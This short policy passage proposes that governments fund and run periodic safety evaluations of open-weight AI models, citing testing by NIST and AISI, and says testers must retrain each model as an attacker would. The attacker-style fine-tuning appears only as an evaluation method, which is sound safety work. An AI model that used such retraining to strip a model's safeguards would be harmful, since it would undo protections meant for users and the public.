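Anyone with enough computing power can test an open-weight model without its developer's help. NIST has done this with Zhipu's model, and AISI has compared open-weight models with closed ones. Governments could take over the periodic assessments and pay for them, starting with the most capable models. This would also cover models from foreign developers who ignore American or European rules. The testers would have to retrain each model as an attacker would, because testing only the original version wouldn't be enough.
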